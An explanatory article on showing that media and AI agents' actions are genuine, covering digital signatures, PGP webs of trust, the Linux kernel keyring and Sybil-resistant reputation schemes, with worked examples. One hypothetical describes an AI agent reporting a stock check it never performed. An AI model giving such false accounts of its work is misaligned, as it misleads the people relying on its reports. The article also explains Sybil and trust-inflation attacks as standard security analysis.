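# Webs of trust and cryptographic proof as evidence that content and AI agents' actions are genuine

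## What does it take to show that content or an agent's action is genuine?

Content authentication is the practice of establishing where a picture, recording or message came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Seals, handwritten signatures and witnesses served this purpose long before computers. Digital files made the task harder, because a copy is identical to its original and a skilled edit may leave no visible trace. Generative AI has made it harder still, because anyone can now produce realistic photographs, video and voices. The question now extends to the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for someone, such as sending messages, placing orders and changing records. People on the receiving end of these actions may want to know who or what is behind them.

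Evidence that content or an agent's action is genuine can come from vouchers or from cryptographic proof. Vouchers are statements by one party that another party, key or item is genuine or reliable. Users of PGP, an encryption program dating from 1991, sign one another's keys to form a web of trust, in which each user judges other keys by the signatures of those they already trust. Buyers' ratings on a marketplace are a looser form of vouching. Cryptographic proof often uses a secret key that a manufacturer builds into a chip. For example, a camera can sign each picture as it takes it, and a server can sign a statement of the software it has loaded. Only some steps in the reasoning fit the common view that vouching gives soft, probabilistic evidence and cryptography gives hard evidence. Distinguishing the meanings of "genuine" helps show which steps do.

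### The claims inside "genuine"

Suppose a newspaper publishes a photograph of a collapsed bridge, and the file carries a digital signature. A reader who calls the picture genuine could mean any of these things:

- The file is unaltered. Every bit is as it was when someone signed it.
- The file came from a certain key. Whoever signed it held one particular secret number.
- That key belongs to a certain person, organisation or device, such as the newspaper or one of its cameras.
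- A sensor recorded a real scene. The image began as light from an actual bridge, and not as the output of an image generator or as a photograph of a screen.
- What the picture asserts is true. It shows the bridge that the caption names, and the bridge fell on the day that the caption gives.

If someone posts an unedited, correctly signed photograph of a bridge that fell in 2019 as this morning's news, what the picture asserts is false, even though it meets every other condition for being genuine. Conversely, an unsigned, recompressed copy of a copy may show exactly what happened.

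The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry body behind Content Credentials, a standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files. C2PA is explicit that a successful check shows only that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a known trust list. The check does not show whether the record is true, and the core standard leaves the identity of the human author to optional extensions. Trust over IP's *How Can We Trust What We See Online?* (2025) describes three specifications, which cover who made the content, how they made it, and whether a message comes from its claimed sender. The article says that together they help answer the question "Can I trust this?" That is fair if trust means knowing the origin, but a false claim can carry an accurate record of origin. The EBU (2025), the association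 of European public broadcasters, treats authentication as one tool for verification, alongside the detection of manipulated media. Verification means finding out whether a piece of information is correct.

An agent's action raises its own set of questions. Suppose an AI agent sends a parts supplier an order for 400 valves on behalf of a firm called Keller, and reports that it has checked Keller's stock and found none. The supplier might ask whether the message came from the agent it names, a modified copy of that agent, or a person at a keyboard. It might also ask who the agent's principal is, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acted. It might ask whether the principal authorised the order, since Keller may run this agent but have limited its spending to £500. Finally, it might ask whether the agent's report is true, since the right software, working for the right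 firm and within its limits, can still report a stock check that never took place.

Whether the agent had permission is a question with no close counterpart in photography. Asking whether the report in the agent's message is true is like asking whether a picture's caption is true. The questions about alteration and keys apply to both the order for valves and the photograph of the bridge.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

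Cryptography deals directly with two of these claims, that a file is unaltered and that it was signed with a certain key. The standard account of digital signatures is the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines a party to include devices and processes as well as people and organisations, so a camera or a software agent can sign in the same way as a person.

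The process normally begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a hash or digest. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a digest chosen in advance, or find two different files with the same digest. Changing one pixel in the picture of the bridge therefore changes the digest, and anyone who has the original digest can detect the change. A digest alone gives little protection, because a forger who replaces the picture can replace the digest as well.

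A key pair closes that gap. It consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can hand to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature on the digest, and everyone else uses the public key to check it. In RSA, the oldest of the three methods that NIST approves, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e), where n is the product of two secret primes. The private key is a number d that is easy to calculate for someone who knows the primes and, as far as anyone has shown for large n, impractical for everyone else. To sign a digest m, the owner computes

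s = m^d mod n,

which is the remainder when n divides m^d. To check the signature, anyone computes s^e mod n and sees whether the result is m.

With the small primes 3 and 11, n = 33, and the exponents can be e = 3 and d = 7. If the digest is 4, the owner computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The verifier computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33, matching the digest. If somebody had altered the file so that its digest became 5, the check would have failed. Anyone can factor 33, but NIST requires an n of at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits. Real schemes also pad the digest before signing it.

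The check gives a yes or a no, and anyone who runs it on the same file with the same public key gets the same answer. NIST points out that a failed check supports no inference about whether the data are correct. It shows only that this signature does not match these data under this key, which also happens when a website recompresses a genuine photograph.

### Whose key is it?

A signature can pass the mathematical check without proving who signed. NIST distinguishes verification, which is only that check, from validation, which also requires a set of assurances about the key. The most important is that the key's owner is who the verifier thinks it is. Without that assurance, NIST observes, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The signature would still pass verification, and the impostor would only have to lie about a name, which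 is much easier than faking someone else's signature.

A certificate is the usual way to show who owns a public key. It is a file that contains the key and its owner's name, signed by a certification authority, an organisation whose job is to check that the key belongs to that owner. The check can be narrow. C2PA explains that before issuing a certificate for a website, the authority confirms that the applicant controls the site's domain name. This doesn't show that the applicant is honest. The verifier also has to establish whose key made the authority's signature, and so on until they reach a trust anchor, which is a key, person or organisation that they accept without further proof. Browsers come with a list of trust anchors.

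A private key can also be stolen, and the thief's signatures will pass the same check as the owner's. Keys, certificates and vouchers that should no longer be trusted therefore have to be revoked, or withdrawn. Typically the issuer publishes a list of what it has revoked, or answers queries, and the verifier has to check. The verifier also needs to know when a signature was made, because signatures from before the theft may still be valid. NIST asks the verifier to make sure that the claimed signer held the private key at the time of signing. A date inside the signed file does not prove this, since a thief can write any date.

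Vouching and hardware are two ways to establish whose key it is. In a web of trust, people who know the owner sign the owner's key, and each user decides how many signatures, and whose, are enough. A certification authority in effect vouches for keys professionally. The hardware method relies on a hardware root of trust, which is a secret key and a minimal amount of code built into a chip. The manufacturer certifies the key, and the chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of which device it is and what software it has loaded. Nobody needs to know the owner personally, but the key identifies only the device and does not show who is holding it.

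The security developer Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, estimates that extracting a private key from a TPM, the security chip found in most PCs, probably costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. NIST also warns that when someone else generates a key pair for its owner, the owner has to trust that party not to masquerade as the owner. This applies to any manufacturer that creates keys outside the chip and then loads them in.

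Vouching is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party controls many identities that appear independent. Douceur named this weakness in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Suppose a system admits any newcomer for whom three existing members vouch. An attacker who gets three identities in can have them vouch for a fourth, a fifth and so on without limit. Douceur proved that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large system meets. Among other things, all participants must have nearly equal computing resources, and everyone must test all newcomers at the same moment. The proof concerns strangers on a network who have no direct physical knowledge of one another, so it has less force for a small group of colleagues who exchange keys in person.

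Hardware keys also require a trusted authority. Douceur's examples include a platform that ties each machine to a key embedded in the device. This may stop Sybil attacks, but only because everyone relies on the company behind the platform to establish which machine is which. Both approaches therefore require the verifier to take somebody's word, and a camera buyer may know as little about how the maker handles its keys as a PGP user knows about a distant signer.

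### From a valid signature to a real event

Forensic scientists have long had to separate what a test shows from what a court wants to know. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, distinguishes source-level questions, such as whether a fibre came from a particular coat, from activity-level questions, such as whether the wearer of the coat struck somebody. An expert who answers one as if it were the other can mislead a jury. A valid signature is source-level evidence because it connects a file to a key, but it does not establish whether the events shown in the file happened.

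The usual measure of how far evidence carries is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

LR = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A rumour spreads that a bridge has collapsed, and then a picture of the collapse appears with a valid signature from a newspaper's key. If the rumour is true, the chance of such a picture appearing is 0.5, since the paper does not get a photographer to every accident. If the rumour is false, the chance is 0.025, which is 0.005 for a stolen key plus 0.02 for a real photograph of something else, whether staged, old or wrongly captioned. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.025 = 20. If one such rumour in five is true, the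 picture raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If the story was far-fetched, with prior odds of 1 to 100, the same picture raises the odds only to 1 to 5, or about 17%.

So a ratio of 20 does not mean that the collapse is 20 times more likely to have happened than not. The Regulator calls that mistake the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. Under the guidance, an expert who can rely only on personal experience should describe the strength of the evidence in words and not give a figure.

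The example also shows which improvements would help. Chips that ruled out key theft would raise the ratio from 20 to 25, and ruling out misleading photographs would raise it to 100. A longer key would make no noticeable difference, because the chance that someone computes a signature without the private key is, at the strength normally required, already far too small to affect the sum. The same signature is close to conclusive evidence that somebody with the newspaper's key signed these exact bits. In this sense, "hard" and "probabilistic" describe steps in an inference. An argument from a camera's signature to a fallen bridge contains both kinds of step, as does an argument that starts from a PGP user's signature on a friend's key.

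Much of public-key cryptography depends on problems that experts have good reason to think would take too much computation to solve, but Hurst (2026) stresses in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that how hard they are remains an open question. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

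Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged a faster move to those standards. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's list of algorithms to look out for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many signatures, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred larger keys and the list might have looked the same without any new attack. Garrett's report that Chrome and Mozilla have both announced moves away from P-256, the most common of these curves, favours Valsorda's reading. The replacements also call for some caution, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, as Schneier (2026) notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

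Software can change algorithms with an update, although C2PA has so far only planned support for post-quantum signatures. Chips are less flexible. According to Garrett, most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, which is much slower at signing. If breaking P-256 costs an attacker more than extracting the key from the chip, a weak key in hardware is probably still safer than a strong key on a disk. Garrett has no figure for the cost of breaking it, and the two companies are not publishing their methods.

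## How does a web of trust decide which keys to believe?

Even the strongest algorithm doesn't protect someone who has the wrong key. Phil Zimmermann suggested in the manual for his program, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (1994), that this may be the most important weakness of public-key cryptography. In his example, Alice posts her public key on an electronic bulletin board, and Charlie breaks in and replaces it with his own key under her name. Charlie can then read messages to Alice that are encrypted with the fake key, re-encrypt them with her real key and send them on, so that neither side notices. He can also sign messages in her name.

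Zimmermann's remedy was to let people act as introducers. If David knows Alice and has her real key, he can sign it for people who already have a good copy of his. Zimmermann thought certification authorities suited companies and governments. But he objected to Privacy Enhanced Mail, a rival scheme for secure email, because its hierarchy of authorities dictated whom people had to trust. PGP users choose their own introducers and collect signatures on their own keys, hoping that a stranger will trust at least one of the signers.

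### Valid keys and trusted introducers

PGP distinguishes between validity and trust. A key is valid if it belongs to the person whose name is on it. Trust is a judgement about whether that person is a good introducer, someone whose signatures on other people's keys should be believed. The program works out validity itself, but the user has to tell it whom to trust. Zimmermann advised users to consider competence as well as honesty, since an honest friend who signs keys without checking them is a poor introducer.

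A key can therefore be valid even if its owner is untrustworthy. Zimmermann said that signing a sociopath's key does not harm the signer's credibility, provided the key really belongs to the sociopath. Trust also does not pass automatically from one person to the next. Zimmermann had a friend who never lied and who believed the President never lied, but trusting the friend was no reason to trust the President. Similarly, Alice's signature on Charlie's key can show that the key is Charlie's without making Charlie an introducer.

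GnuPG, the free program that many people now use in place of the original PGP, accepts a key as valid by default if the user has signed it, if one fully trusted introducer has signed it, or if three marginally trusted introducers have. Full trust means that the introducer's signature counts as much as the user's own, while marginal trust is for people who understand key signing and generally check keys properly. A signature counts only if the signer's own key is valid, and the chain of signatures back to the user can have at most five steps. The 1994 version of PGP treated two marginal signatures as equal to a full one. Users can adjust the thresholds in both programs.

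Suppose Nadia has met Omar, Petra, Quinn and Rosa and signed their keys. She trusts Omar fully and the other three marginally, and has not yet given a trust level to anyone else. Five more keys then arrive with signatures from people in her circle:

| Key | Signed by | Valid for Nadia? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's | Omar | Yes: one fully trusted introducer is enough |
| Tess's | Petra, Quinn | No: two marginally trusted introducers are one too few |
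| Uma's | Petra, Quinn, Rosa | Yes: three marginally trusted introducers are enough |
| Victor's | Sam | No: Sam's key is valid, but Nadia has not made him an introducer |
| Wen's | Tess | No: Tess's own key is not valid, so her signature does not count |

Tess's key gets an intermediate grade, which *The PGP Trust Model* calls marginal validity, meaning that the key may be genuine but the user cannot be sure. If Nadia decides that Sam is careful and gives him full trust, Victor's key, three steps away from her own, becomes valid too. She could extend the chain further, but a key six steps away would not be valid even if she fully trusted everyone in between.

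Nadia's trust settings stay on her own computer. PGP leaves them out when it copies a key for somebody else, because Zimmermann regarded them as private opinions. Another user with the same keys and signatures but different trust settings may accept Tess's key and reject Sam's, so whether a key is valid depends on the user.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. It gives a signature five steps away the same weight as one that is one step away, and marginal signatures have no effect until there are three. It also ignores how the signers got their information.

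### Putting numbers on the signatures

Suppose that Petra, Quinn and Rosa have each checked Uma's key separately, and that each check has a 0.7 chance of being sound. The chance that all three are unsound is 0.3^3 = 0.027, so the chance that at least one is sound is

1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973.

Now suppose that none of them has met Uma, and all three copied her key from the same web page, which has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the page is wrong, all three are wrong, so the chance that the key is hers is also 0.7. Nadia sees the same three signatures in both cases, and GnuPG accepts the key each time.

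Zimmermann told users to sign a key only if they had independent, firsthand knowledge of whose it was, and preferably only if the owner had handed it to them. The figure of 0.973 is reasonable if signers follow this advice, but a signature doesn't show whether they did.

The cryptographer Ueli Maurer formalized this reasoning in *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996). His model starts with statements a user believes, such as "this key is Omar's" and "Omar is trustworthy", and with certificates and recommendations that other people have signed. It then applies fixed rules to derive new statements. If Nadia believes that a key is Omar's, trusts him to certify keys, and has his certificate for Sam's key, she can conclude that Sam's key is genuine. At the model's second level of trust, Nadia would also trust Omar to recommend other introducers. If he recommended Sam, she could then accept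 Sam's certificate for Victor's key without judging Sam herself.

In the probabilistic version, Nadia gives each starting statement a probability. Her confidence in a conclusion is the total probability of all the combinations of starting statements that imply it. If she is 95% sure of Omar's key and 80% sure that he certifies carefully, and she has his certificate for Sam, her confidence in Sam's key is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. When two chains of signatures both run through Omar, this method counts the doubt about him only once, because he appears in the model. It cannot account in the same way for the web page that misled Petra, Quinn and Rosa, because the page is not in the model.

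A single probability can also hide how much evidence supports it. A figure of 0.5 might describe an introducer who has been wrong in half of many known cases, or a complete stranger. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), separates the two cases by using three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The unreliable introducer would get (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the stranger (0, 0, 1).

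When an opinion passes through an introducer, doubt about the introducer turns into uncertainty about the key. Suppose Nadia's opinion of Omar is (b1, d1, u1) and Omar's opinion of Sam's key is (b2, d2, u2). Nadia's resulting opinion of the key is

b = b1·b2, d = b1·d2, u = d1 + u1 + b1·u2.

With (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Omar and (0.9, 0, 0.1) for the key, she gets (0.72, 0, 0.28). Her distrust of Omar does not count as evidence that the key is fake, which is sensible because a careless introducer can still be right.

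A second operation combines independent opinions about the same key. If Petra, Quinn and Rosa each supply (0.7, 0, 0.3), the result is (0.875, 0, 0.125). The 0.875 is more cautious than 0.973 because this operation adds up amounts of evidence, while the earlier sum gave the probability that at least one check was sound. Subjective logic also has an averaging operation for opinions that rest on the same evidence. It would correctly leave the three opinions at (0.7, 0, 0.3), but Nadia would have to know about the web page to choose it.

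A recent design for AI agents uses the simpler assumption that every path is independent. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, describe a system in which agents publish signed statements that another agent has some capability, each with a confidence w between 0 and 1. To judge agent B, agent A starts from introducers that its human operator has chosen and follows every path of up to four steps that leads to B. The score is

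trust(A, B) = 1 − Π (1 − d^|p| · Π w),

where the outer product runs over the paths, the inner one multiplies the confidences along a path, and |p| is the number of steps in it. The decay factor d is normally 0.5, so each further step halves a path's weight. Three two-step paths with full confidence contribute 0.25 each, for a score of 1 − 0.75^3 = 0.578.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that when two paths share a step, the formula counts its support twice, which always raises the score. For two paths of two steps each that share one step, they put the error at no more than 1/16. This can be checked by assuming full confidence at every step, in which case the formula gives 1 − 0.75^2 = 0.4375. If each halving is treated as a 0.5 chance that a step holds, counting the shared step once gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^2) = 0.375, which is 1/16 lower.

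However, the error grows with the number of paths. If ten two-step paths all begin with the same introducer, the formula gives 0.944, while counting that introducer once gives slightly less than 0.5. The limit of 1/16 applies only to a pair of paths, so the error can be much larger when one popular introducer has vouched for many agents. Larsen and Moghaddam have not measured how large the bias is in practice.

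### The Linux kernel's keyring

On a security mailing list in December 2025, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked whether anything uses the "cobweb of trust". One reply pointed to the developers of Debian, a version of Linux. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel developers sign their official releases so that users can check their downloads. Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* traces the project's approach to 2011, when attackers broke into the servers of kernel.org, its main distribution site. Since then, the administrators have assumed that any part of the infrastructure could be compromised at any time, and have asked users to trust the developers rather than the infrastructure.

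The Linux kernel project keeps its developers' public keys in a shared repository, which replaced public keyservers that have mostly gone offline. According to kernel.org's page *Kernel developer PGP keyring*, a newcomer's key needs at least one signature from a key already in the repository. Each key must have a chain of signatures that anyone can trace back to Linus Torvalds, the head maintainer, but the page sets no maximum length for the chain.

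Other sources give higher numbers, partly because they describe a different requirement. *Getting a kernel.org account* explains that an account, which is mainly for maintainers, requires signatures from at least two existing account holders. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* gives the same figure for joining the web of trust as a whole, which is stricter than the keyring's own rule. The account requirement also seems to have changed over time, since Chen-Yu's 2018 talk *taiwan on the map* put it at three or more signatures.

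The keyring is still growing, with seven new keys in about two weeks of 2026 according to the repository's log, *Kernel developers PGP keys*. Users are told to import Torvalds's key and give it full trust. Under GnuPG's classic rule, this validates only the keys that Torvalds has signed personally, because the user does not yet trust the owners of those keys as introducers. The update script checks that the latest change to the repository is signed with a key that Torvalds or the user has signed directly. A user who follows these steps therefore relies mostly on the repository's maintainer for more distant keys, though others can check the maintainer's work using the published paths to Torvalds.

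In this respect the kernel's web of trust has come to resemble the central authority that Zimmermann wanted to avoid, although users can still choose other introducers. Some other webs of trust also resemble a central authority. In *Questions about web of trust*, Hansen (2026) guesses that the web of trust is most often used inside companies, where one company key signs all the employees' keys.

Ryabitsev concedes that very few people understand how the web of trust works, and recommends combining it with "trust on first use". Under this method, GnuPG treats the first key it sees for a person as valid and warns the user if a different one appears later. This can detect a replaced key, but it doesn't help if the first key came from an impostor.

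Old signatures can also become insecure. Kleine-König (2025), in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, pointed out that many kernel developers signed one another's keys years ago using SHA-1, a hash function that GnuPG no longer considers secure. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin had shown the danger in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020) by constructing two PGP keys with different names such that a signature on one was also valid for the other. The keyring's maintainers have been removing SHA-1 signatures, which eliminates some of the paths to Torvalds. Kleine-König changed the keyring's software to ignore these signatures, which weakened the developer's own connection and affected some others more severely.

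If people meet again, they can repair the damage with new signatures. Someone replacing a key can also use the old one to sign the new one, as Hansen did before revoking a key in 2017. That signature is evidence only while the old key is secure, because an attacker who can forge the old key's signatures could use them to vouch for a false new key.

### What a signature on a key means

After the 2011 break-in, kernel developers had to build a web of trust quickly, and they disagreed about what a signer should check. Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, told them to verify keys in person. A phone call was acceptable only if the signer knew the other person extremely well and would be willing to testify in court to that person's identity. In the same discussion, Adrian Bunk said it was a common mistake to sign a key without ever having seen the owner's passport or a similar document, however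 long the two had known each other. Ted Ts'o, whose answer Bunk quotes, preferred the courtroom test and said that any American high-school student knows how easy it is to get around an ID check.

A passport connects a key to a legal name, while long acquaintance connects it to the person whose work the signer knows. With either test, nobody else can see how carefully the signer checked, a problem Frank Eigler raised in a message to which Kletnieks replied. Eigler thought this made identification reliable for only one step, to the people a user had checked personally, whereas GnuPG's limit is five steps.

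The sharpest exchange was about what accepting a key as valid implies. Chris Friesen argued that a web of trust only associates a person with a key. If Torvalds signed Bunk's key, anyone who trusted Torvalds as an introducer should accept it as Bunk's, whatever they thought of Bunk. Gleixner was angry at the idea that signed keys could replace personal trust, but gave the signature much the same meaning. The signature would make Gleixner fairly sure that Bunk was using the key, but it would not entitle Bunk to a kernel.org account. Both positions fit Zimmermann's distinction between a valid key and a trustworthy owner, but they left open how the project should decide whom to trust with its code.

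Torvalds's answer was to look at how people behave. Brown reports in *Zack's Kernel News* that, in a separate discussion that year, Torvalds said that "*real* trust comes from people, not from signatures". He had checked a few signatures after the break-in, but he was mostly convinced by reading the code changes and emails and finding that their authors acted as he expected. Unlike a key signature, this kind of evidence helps show whether the work is sound as well as who sent it, but it requires a reader who already knows the people involved.

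Under kernel.org's current rules, set out in *Getting a kernel.org account*, people who sign a key are in effect stating that they have worked with its owner and vouch for the owner's identity. The aim is not to check government documents. Signers can verify someone by video if they have met or worked with them before, and can ask about patches and discussions the two have shared. They are told to insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) argues that the whole arrangement is outdated and should be replaced.

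Shared work is good evidence that the person on a video call wrote the patches, but it doesn't show why. LF Decentralized Trust describes the attack on XZ, a widely used Linux utility, in which a fictitious developer spent two years earning the position of maintainer. Requiring a video call would have made that deception harder. But after two years, colleagues could still have truthfully said that they had worked with such a developer, and their signatures would have been valid.

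## Can a network of vouchers limit the influence of fake identities?

The attacker behind XZ spent two years on a single fictitious developer. A Sybil attack can take much less effort, because one person can open accounts in bulk. Under GnuPG's rule, a single attacker whom Nadia fully trusts can make any number of fake keys valid for her. Several defences try to make the damage depend on how many honest people the attacker has fooled rather than how many accounts the attacker has opened.

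### The price of a new identity

Douceur explained that without an authority, the only direct way to check that two strangers are different parties is to set a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as replying within a short time, storing a large amount of unique data or solving a computational puzzle. Participants need nearly equal computing power for this to work, because an attacker with 1,000 times as much as the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. The tests also have to be simultaneous, because otherwise one machine can solve any number of puzzles in turn under new names.

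Vouching also creates a timing problem. Suppose that 3,000 honest members each test newcomers properly, but at times of their own choosing, and that the system accepts anyone vouched for by three members. One ordinary machine can pass the test under one name for three members, under another name for the next three, and so on, until it has 1,000 accepted identities, even though every member followed the rules.

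Something therefore has to limit how many identities each person can create. An authority could issue personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a distinct person without revealing who they are. Otherwise, creating an identity has to require money, effort or some other limited resource.

The difficulty of getting a new identity matters even when people use only one at a time, because someone who cheats can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied a game in which many players meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. The players can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in this game supports significantly more cooperation. When names are easy to replace, honest newcomers therefore get the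 same poor treatment as returning cheats.

Another option is an entry fee, which Loiseau (2016) lists in *Network Economics* as a remedy for people returning under new names. Traupman points out that the fee is hard to set, since one that deters misbehaviour may also discourage legitimate users.

### Scores that look the same to everyone

Many reputation systems publish one score for each member. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that such scores are open to Sybil attacks if they are symmetric, meaning that they depend only on the pattern of links and not on who the members are. The only exceptions are trivial, such as giving everyone the same score.

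The proof works by copying the network. Suppose Ann has the highest score and Mallory has a lower one. Mallory creates a fake copy of every member and of every voucher between them. Swapping each member with their copy leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric score must rate the fake Ann as highly as the real one, and Mallory now controls an identity tied for first place. Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric scores fail even when the attacker may add only one identity.

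The copying attack fails against someone who starts from people they know. Nadia knows the real Ann, and no chain of vouchers leads from Nadia to the fake half of the network. A score calculated from Nadia's position can therefore be zero for every fake identity, but she and a stranger will then see different scores for the same person.

A simple average of ratings is symmetric, and an attacker can manipulate it without copying anything. If 50 buyers give a seller an average of 3 stars, 150 fake accounts giving 5 stars each raise the average to 4.5. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many such systems rely on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about malicious users for protection.

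EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks from 2003, can fall on either side of the line. Each participant i divides its trust among the others according to its experience of them, and c_ij is the share that goes to participant j. The score of j is

t_j = (1 − a) · Σ c_ij t_i + a · p_j,

where the sum runs over all participants i, p is a starting distribution of trust, and a is the weight it receives. If p is equal for everyone, the score is symmetric. A group of fakes that trust only one another then ends up with a share of the total trust equal to its share of the accounts, so 900 fakes beside 100 honest members hold 90%.

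EigenTrust instead gives the starting trust to a few trust anchors, which are peers chosen in advance. The fakes then get no trust until honest members trust some of them. Suppose a is 0.2 and honest members direct 1% of all trust to the fakes. If the fakes keep it circulating among themselves, their total T satisfies T = 0.8 × (0.01 + T), so they hold 4% of all trust, however many fakes there are.

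A drawback of EigenTrust is that everyone has to accept the same chosen peers. For this reason, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) does not class it as fully distributed. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a more general trade-off among resisting Sybil attacks, doing without trusted parties and working across many applications.

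### Trust as a limited flow

Raph Levien and Alexander Aiken proposed a different defence for public-key certificates in 1998, and Levien used a version of it on Advogato, a website where free-software developers certified one another. The calculation starts from a few seed accounts. Each account can pass on only a limited amount of trust, with lower limits for accounts further from the seeds, and each account the site accepts uses up one unit. The site calculates the maximum flow, the most trust that can pass from the seeds to all the accounts together without exceeding any limit, and accepts the accounts that this flow reaches.

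The security comes from a standard theorem about networks, which says that a flow cannot exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates its source from its destination. All trust that reaches fake accounts has to cross attack edges, which are links from honest participants to identities that the attacker controls. If a million fake accounts lie behind 5 attack edges, each with a capacity of 2, the accounts together can get at most 5 × 2 = 10 units of trust. Adding another million fake accounts would not raise that limit, but having 500 such attack edges would raise it to 1,000 units.

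Advogato capped the capacity of accounts rather than links, so the maximum number of fakes it could accept depends on the capacity of the honest members who have certified a fake. An attacker therefore gains more by deceiving a member close to a seed, where capacity is higher, than one at the edge.

The limit of 10 units also holds only if Nadia calculates one flow for all the accounts together. If she calculates a separate maximum flow to each account, each of the million fakes can score 10, because every calculation can reuse the same five links. Stannat and colleagues make this objection to scores based on maximum flow. No fake can outscore the attacker's original identity, but the fakes' total score can grow without limit.

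Starting from the viewer's own position is therefore not enough to limit the influence of fakes. The *NostrAgent* formula starts there but counts every path separately. One four-step path gives a score of 1/16, but an attacker who deceives a single introducer and creates enough fakes to provide 100 such paths can raise the score to 1 − (15/16)^100 ≈ 0.998.

Stannat and colleagues state that maximum flow protects rankings as well as scores, but Loiseau states that it does not protect rankings. A small example supports Loiseau. If Mallory scores 5 and a rival scores 8, of which 5 comes through Mallory, then Mallory can move ahead by withdrawing that link, which cuts the rival's score to 3. According to Loiseau's lecture, PathRank, which ranks participants by their shortest path from the viewer, protects both scores and rankings.

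### Meeting by random walk

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, use random walks and need no central calculation. A random walk starts at one account and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. If there are few attack edges, a short walk from an honest account will probably stay among honest accounts.

Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) explain SybilLimit in *SoK* through a simplified version. An honest verifier and a newcomer each draw links at random from the network, and the verifier accepts the newcomer if both drew at least one of the same links. In a network with a million links, one draw each would almost never match. With 1,000 draws each, the expected number of matches is 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1. With 3,000 draws each, it is 9, and the chance of no match is about 1 in 8,000.

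Nobody has a list of all the links to draw from, so each party takes the last link of each of its random walks. The verifier's walks mostly end among honest accounts and the fakes' walks mostly end among fakes, so their last links rarely match. Because some walks cross an attack edge, SybilLimit also limits how many newcomers can match on any one of the verifier's links.

In a network of a million users, SybilLimit accepts roughly 10 to 30 fakes per attack edge, so 5 attack edges let in 50 to 150 fakes and 500 let in 5,000 to 15,000. The number per attack edge grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the number of users. SybilGuard uses longer walks and accepts many more fakes, and its limit per attack edge grows in proportion to √n · log n.

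These guarantees depend on attack edges being scarce and on the honest part of the network being so well connected that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere in it.

### Honest people who look like fakes

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other defences, treating each as a way to rank accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted account. On an artificial network of two communities with 256 members each, the four methods ranked accounts within each community differently, but all placed the trusted account's community first. Results on Facebook data were similar.

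In effect, the methods detect communities. An honest person in a distant community can look much like a fake, because only a few links lead to either. If the verifier relaxes the threshold to admit the distant community, fakes with similar connections get in too. Viswanath and colleagues also showed that an attack can be far more effective with a few links to carefully chosen members than with random links.

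The assumption that attack edges are scarce is also doubtful. Alvisi and colleagues took a Facebook network of 63,392 people in New Orleans and attached an exact fake copy of it. They measured conductance, which is low when a network has a bottleneck between two large parts. When 1% of the attacker's attempted links succeeded, making 8,119 attack edges, conductance fell from 0.020 to 0.005, and the bottleneck made the attack detectable. When 10% succeeded, making 81,434 attack edges, conductance was 0.020 again and there was no bottleneck to detect. In that case the attacker had more attack edges than fake accounts, so a bound on fake accounts per attack edge would not have excluded any of them.

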